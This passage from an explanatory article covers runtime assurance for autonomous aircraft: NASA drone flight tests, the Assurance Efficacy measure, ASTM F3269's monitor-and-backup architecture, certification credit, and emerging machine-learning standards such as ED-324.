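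The tests also seldom completed a backup manoeuvre, because the pilot usually took over soon after the autopilot changed mode. Ancel and colleagues say they did not intend to evaluate what the autopilot did after that point. One exception was flight F102, in which the drone completed a landing that the system had ordered. The flights are therefore good evidence that the monitors and the switch can work together on a small drone, but they do not demonstrate the safety guarantee that Neogi asks for.

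### Measuring how much risk a backup removes

Even a system that met all the conditions could differ from another in how much safety it added. Neogi, Young and Dill proposed Assurance Efficacy (AE) as a way to compare such systems. They define it as the reduction in the operational risk from a hazard, compared with the risk from the same hazard in the unmitigated system. They give the definition in words, but one could write it as

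AE(m, A, h) = R(h) − R(h | m, A)

where R(h) is the risk from hazard h without the mitigation, and R(h | m, A) is the risk that remains with mitigation m in architecture A.

The definition includes the architecture because how much risk a manoeuvre removes depends on how early the monitor triggers it and how often it does so needlessly. Designers can also keep the manoeuvres fixed and compare architectures, for example to see whether checking the position five times a second removes noticeably more risk than checking it once a second.

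The measure gets harder to use when one manoeuvre affects several hazards. Neogi and her co-authors give an example with two mitigations and two hazards but no numbers, so the scores below are invented to fit it. A score above 5 means people could die.

| | No mitigation | First mitigation | Second mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from hazard 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Risk from hazard 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
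| Total | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The first mitigation is better if only hazard 1 is present, and the second is better if only hazard 2 is present. When both are present, the second removes more risk in total (8 points against 7), but it leaves hazard 1 at a level where people could die. The first brings both hazards below that level, so the mitigation with the largest total reduction may be the wrong choice.

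If a risk of death counted for 100 points instead of 10, the totals would favour the first mitigation. The result therefore depends on the scores, which somebody has to choose. NASA's drones followed a fixed priority order instead of calculating totals. A fixed order is easier to check, but it can also lead to bad choices, as the descent over the virtual crowd suggests.

Neogi and her co-authors say that AE gives only a partial order, so some pairs of mitigations cannot be ranked. Two mitigations are incomparable if they have no hazard in common, or if they reduce the risk from one hazard by the same amount in different ways. Suppose a crash would kill ten people and happens once in 1,000 flights, an average of 0.01 deaths per flight. A parachute that halves the number of deaths lowers the average to 0.005, and so does a better motor that halves the number of crashes. Giving both the same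 AE would hide the fact that a crash still kills ten people with the better motor, but only five with the parachute.

The rule has an odd consequence that the paper does not discuss. If the motor reduced the average slightly more than the parachute, the definition would seem to rank the motor higher, even though the reason for calling the two incomparable would be just as strong.

The authors also warn against turning AE into a number. A risk estimate is hard to validate for an aircraft that exists only as a concept, and rare events, unexpected interactions or wrong assumptions about the surroundings can make the usual estimates unreliable. They suggest also considering indirect signs, such as the complexity of the mitigation, the uncertainty about it and how well it works when conditions change. One simple, independent backup may be preferable to several with complicated logic for choosing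 among them. They leave defining and validating these signs to future work.

That warning is sound, but it gives designers little to apply. The paper calls AE "a parameter, criteria, or perspective" and uses it to cover risk reduction, the cost of a mitigation, and the difficulty of assuring that mitigation. These can conflict, because a backup that removes much of the risk may also be very hard to assure. For now, AE is more useful as a set of questions for comparing designs than as a measurement.

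The 2022 paper described flight testing as a first step towards finding out whether the concept is useful. In their 2024 paper, Ancel and colleagues cite it for the runtime assurance approach but report no AE value. Their flights could hardly have produced one, because the hazards were mostly virtual and the pilot usually ended the manoeuvres before anyone could see how they turned out. Estimating AE would require comparable situations with and without the intervention, and a count of any new dangers the intervention created.

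### From the test range to wildfires

NASA next considered the system for aircraft that fight wildfires. Revolinsky, Dill and colleagues assessed how well the existing safety functions addressed the hazards of a planned wildfire demonstration in *In-time Safety Management Capabilities for Wildland Fire Management Aircraft Operations* (2023). That demonstration was the first in a series that moves through increasingly difficult settings, from rural firefighting to hurricane recovery in cities, as Neogi told a panel covered in Aerospace America's *Panel Delves into Autonomy UAS Advances in Disaster Response*.

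Neogi presented this work at a robotics workshop in May 2025. In the abstract, Neogi (2025) describes a fire three to five years in the future, with 10 to 15 crewed and uncrewed aircraft sharing the same restricted airspace. Operating there would be much harder than in the Langley tests, which involved one drone and a pilot ready to take over. Landing immediately could put a drone into the fire, and hovering could leave it in the path of a crewed aircraft.

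*In-time aviation safety management systems for increasingly autonomous wildland firefighting operations*, a set of slides by Neogi (2025), lists the same onboard functions, including Safeguard, the risk assessment and the switch, as an independent runtime assurance framework. The slides report no flights of that framework over a fire. Their field result comes from ODIN-Fire, a tool that combines data from satellites, weather models and sensors on power lines. In December 2023, it detected a prescribed burn near Ramona, California, and alerted the authorities. This result is useful for finding fires, but it does not test whether a monitor and a backup can keep an aircraft safe near one.

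The abstract includes a plan to explore the "efficacy" of reducing risk during operations, but the slides contain no AE value and no comparison of mitigations. Meanwhile, Ancel and colleagues had begun to study how their system should coordinate with one that avoids other aircraft, since both may send commands to the same drone at once.

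## What runtime assurance can contribute to certification

Good results on a test range, or a favourable Assurance Efficacy, help a manufacturer only if the regulator gives certification credit for them, meaning that it accepts them as evidence towards meeting a certification requirement. In their 2022 paper, Neogi and colleagues observed that traditional certification relies on evidence from the design phase and does not usually give credit for runtime assurance. Operators usually provide safety in service separately, through procedures, restrictions and training.

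Suppose a neural network has a role that calls for level A, but its developers can support only level C. They add a monitor and a backup built to level A. The manufacturer could leave the network at level C if it received full credit for the monitor and backup. Without credit, the network would still have to reach level A, and the monitor would add cost without making approval easier. Most real cases would fall between these two. Neogi notes in her 2025 slides that current standards already allow some relief from design assurance levels for certain architectures, with restrictions.

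### ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International has tried to put runtime assurance into a form that regulators could use. The first edition of its standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only uncrewed aircraft and is the one Neogi and colleagues cite. ASTM still wrote the second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), with uncrewed aircraft in mind, but says it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems.

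The revision also removed the word "flight" from the title. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the protected system can be a whole aircraft or just its propulsion, so an intervention need not change the flight path. They do not name Neogi among the contributors.

The standard has four trusted components around the complex function:

| Component in F3269 | Counterpart in Neogi's description | Task |
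|---|---|---|
| Input manager | None | Checks data before the other components use it |
| Safety monitor | Monitor, and the decision part of the switch | Detects misbehaviour and chooses which function has control |
| RTA switch | Switch | Passes on the output that the monitor has chosen |
| Recovery function | Backup function | Keeps the system within its safe bounds |

The main addition is the input manager, which would reject implausible sensor readings, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees or a jump in position that the drone's measured speed rules out. Without this check, even a correctly programmed monitor could make the wrong decision because of a faulty sensor.

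Designers must develop all four components to the level set by a safety assessment of what could happen if the complex function failed. If the function's role calls for level A, the components around it also need level A, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. This supports the reading that Neogi's "desired" level is the one the function should have had. The monitor can reach that level because it can be conventional software. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (2024) assesses RTLola, a language for specifying monitors, against the objectives of DO-178C, including requirements tracing, which is difficult for a neural network.

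Designers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which it can actually protect the aircraft. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the conditions in which each backup works, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, the coverage is

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

At least one backup and at least one monitor must work. A drone might have a position monitor that needs six satellites and a hover that is reliable in winds of up to 10 m/s. In a 12 m/s wind, it would be outside its coverage even with perfect satellite reception, and the designer would have to either rule out such flights or add a backup that can handle the wind. An airplane that has lost its only engine and cannot glide to a landing site is outside any coverage. The standard does not apply there, so it leaves the problem of the missing safe default unsolved.

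Several of its other requirements match the engineering problems described earlier. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches. Keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate is only a recommendation, as is not using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

ASTM expects the practice to help regulators accept functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods. However, it wrote in the 2021 edition that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions. An FAA software specialist supplied one of the standard's examples, but this does not commit the agency to accepting the standard. In March 2026, ASTM's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as active, showed no later revision, and did not mention acceptance by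 any regulator.

### How much work a monitor saves

If a regulator did give credit, the savings in the first certification might be small. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) is a case study of a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, based on a reference design from Uber. NASA and the FAA funded the study, and the contractors who carried it out planned the development of the aircraft's flight controls twice, once conventionally and once with runtime assurance around an automatic landing function.

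In the second version, the advanced landing software had a low assurance level. The monitor, the switch and a simpler set of controls had a high one. If the monitor saw trouble coming, a highly trained pilot would continue the flight with the simpler controls. The team then counted the assurance activities that each plan required:

| | Conventional | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and system activities | 110 | 110 |
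| Software activities | 880 | 848 |
| Software activities, stricter certification criteria | 1,024 | 983 |

The reduction in software activities is about 4% in both cases. Peterson and colleagues expect a larger benefit when the company later improves the landing software. The monitor would not need checking again, and they estimate that an update might require up to seven times fewer activities.

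These counts are a poor measure of effort, because one activity may take an afternoon and another several months. The team also realised during the study that setting the monitor's boundaries would take substantial effort, which they did not measure and which could easily outweigh 32 saved activities. The backup also relies on a skilled pilot. Peterson and colleagues assume that air taxi companies will start with expert pilots and later employ people with minimal training, who could not safely take over with the simpler controls. The landing software might then need certification as a primary system, although by then the company would have flight data to support it.

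NASA researchers have also questioned whether a monitor should reduce the assurance work on the complex function at all. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) offers preliminary recommendations to inform the FAA and standards bodies, and agrees with most of F3269. But where ASTM presents runtime assurance as a possible alternative to design-time assurance, Brat and Pai hold that the complex function must still meet all its assurance obligations, because the parts may interact in hazardous ways once joined and work on the complex function provides another layer of defence.

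They also point out that ASTM's own warning against poor design needs some standard of what counts as poor, and the usual assurance objectives supply one. This is a good argument for requiring some assurance of the complex function. But if regulators applied all the objectives, a neural network that cannot meet them would be as hard to certify as before. A regulator could instead relax the objectives that make no sense for a neural network, such as tracing each weight to a requirement, and keep the rest.

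### What independence is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the complex function still matters. Suppose it does something dangerous once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to correct one such event in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the rate of uncorrected events is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This rate, 10⁻⁷ per hour, equals the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure on a commuter airplane. If the complex function instead misbehaved every ten hours, the rate with the same monitor and backup would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times higher.

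A shared cause of failure can do just as much damage. Keep the original numbers, but suppose that 1% of the complex function's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both use the same power supply. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

Improving the monitor barely lowers the total, because almost all of it comes from the 1% of events that disable the monitor. To lower the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, the designers would have to reduce these shared failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

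The calculation is also too favorable to software, because it treats each missed intervention as a random event. A programming error in the monitor will cause a miss every time the same situation comes up.

### Claims, evidence and expertise

A manufacturer therefore has to support a claim of independence with an argument, and Neogi has proposed a general form for such arguments. She presented it to an FAA meeting in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (2024) and again in her 2025 slides. It has three parts, adapted from the 2007 National Research Council report on dependable software: explicit claims, evidence and expertise.

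An explicit claim states what the system will do, under which assumptions and to what level of assurance. Neogi stresses that the same machine-learning component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. Developers therefore have to check the component and the assumptions, and check that together they produce the required safety.

Suppose a tailwind reduces the braking of the drone that flies at 10 m/s and has to switch 35 m from its boundary, from 2 m/s² to 1.5 m/s². The drone now needs about 43 m to stop, so it crosses the boundary by 8 m even if the monitor and the switch work exactly as specified. Neogi wants developers to validate assumptions about the environment both at design time and during operations. In this case, a monitor could check the wind during flight.

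The scheme takes account of architecture through three connected arguments. The first is that the components' specifications and the assumptions are together enough to meet the safety requirement. The second, the independence argument, is that only certain components matter at a given assurance level. The third is a detailed argument that those components behave as they should. To argue independence for the drone, the developers would try to show that the route planner cannot disable the monitor, block the brakes or make the drone exceed the assumed speed. If they succeed, the planner does not need to meet the monitor's assurance level. Runtime assurance would need credit for this step.

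The evidence combines testing, analysis and a record of the development process, since testing alone cannot cover a learned component. Some of it is routine, such as proof that the software on the aircraft is the version the developers tested. Expertise means developers know the best practices and depart from them only when necessary. Neogi would also have evaluators examine the staff's qualifications, the organisation's track record and how it collected its training data. A track record is the least convincing of these for a new technology, because experience with conventional avionics may not carry over to neural networks.

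Neogi also says in her 2024 slides that, even with runtime assurance, machine-learning components need re-evaluation as they change, to check whether the safety argument still holds. If an update lets the planner fly at 20 m/s instead of 10, the unchanged monitor will still switch at 35 m, when the drone needs 120 m. She also warns of "criticality creep", in which people come to rely on a component for more important tasks than its assurance level allows.

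Paul, Prince and colleagues try arguments of this general kind on a demanding example in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored report from July 2026. The example is a set of neural networks that help to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The report organises the case around three "overarching properties". Roughly, intent means that the developers have specified the right behaviour, correctness means that the product behaves that way, and innocuity means that nothing else in it does unacceptable harm. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. The report is not FAA policy.

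The hypothetical system has three cameras, each with its own network, but this redundancy may not protect it in the dark. On images from a flight simulator, a network trained on all lighting conditions had a prediction error (mean squared loss) of 15.7 at night, compared with less than 4 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies. If all three units run that network, their performance will degrade at the same time when it gets dark.

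Each unit also has a filter that rejects unusual images, so that the network produces no output instead of a wrong one. But Paul and colleagues classify both misleading steering corrections and the loss of all corrections as catastrophic, so the filter is useful only if the aircraft has another way to steer.

### When the backup is a person

That other way could be a pilot. F3269 allows a person to serve as the complex function or the recovery function. In the FAA specialist's example, a learning autopilot has an automatic backup, and a pilot can also disconnect the autopilot.

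In their May 2025 talk on human-machine teams, Neogi and colleagues give reasons not to rely on this too easily. Monitoring within a team is never perfect, because people and machines differ in what they know, what information they have, and when they check things. In one comparison, the task was to detect that an aircraft did not have enough battery to finish its mission. How well the monitoring worked depended on how team members shared the relevant information and on what counted as a correct detection.

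A person also needs time to understand the situation. If a remote pilot takes five seconds longer than the automatic backup to start braking the drone, the switching distance grows from 35 m to 85 m. Neogi and colleagues say that a pilot must have the ability and the awareness to intervene, or designers must reproduce the pilot's contribution another way. They add that the industry has no agreed guide for validating assumptions about how crews will react. New ways of sharing control will therefore need fresh experiments.

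They are also concerned about cases where one team member has the authority to act and another is responsible for the result. One of their examples is a proposed automatic hover mode for an aircraft changing from wing-borne to vertical flight. Runtime assurance can create the same mismatch when a backup takes control from a pilot who remains responsible for the flight.

They advise that "design assurance will keep you happy, but dissimilarity will keep you alive." Two backups that work in different ways are less likely to fail together, whereas the three runway networks might all fail in the dark. They also recommend accepting reduced performance at each layer of fallback, since any layer can fail. A crude way of descending under control may be worth having even if nobody would choose it for a normal landing.

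### Whether to write the standards now

Neogi recommends using machine learning only when necessary, because simplicity is key to getting enough assurance at a reasonable cost. She advises developers to start on the ground, with tasks such as searching large databases of safety reports, where a wrong answer does not endanger a flight. Learned functions in aircraft would come next, with all training done beforehand. The first of these would be functions whose outputs are easy to check and correct.

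Neogi also thinks standards bodies should begin with functions that have actionable specifications and that engineers already know how to build and assure conventionally, and should agree on what counts as sufficient evidence. She warns that premature standards could create technical debt or even "set back the entire aviation industry". For example, developers might learn to satisfy a list of objectives that turns out to have little to do with safety, and regulators might then find the list hard to withdraw.

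In the abstract of a talk at a March 2025 meeting sponsored by the standards body SAE International, Neogi said that the lack of assurance methods makes development too expensive to be economical and delays adoption. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires that the technology be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. Without a common standard, each manufacturer has to negotiate how to show this.

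SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard since 2019. They made the case for it in a presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard would leave the existing guidelines in place and fill only the gap that machine learning creates. The draft covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only functions at level C or below. It leaves out information security and human factors.

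These limits address part of Neogi's concern, but under the FAA's older circular for small airplanes, level C is the usual level for primary software whose failure could be catastrophic on a light single-engine airplane. The draft also treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This fits poorly with Neogi's point that safety depends on the whole system, although the draft derives the component's requirements from the system level.

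The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE were then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The delay suggests that the committee is finding it difficult to agree, but also that it is not rushing the document.

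In principle, a manufacturer could combine the two standards for a role that requires level A by developing the neural network to level C under ED-324 and the monitor and backup to level A under F3269. The regulator would have to give credit for the architecture, and that remains unsettled in the FAA's research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report published in June on work that ended in 2024, assessed runtime assurance among other methods. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI interact.
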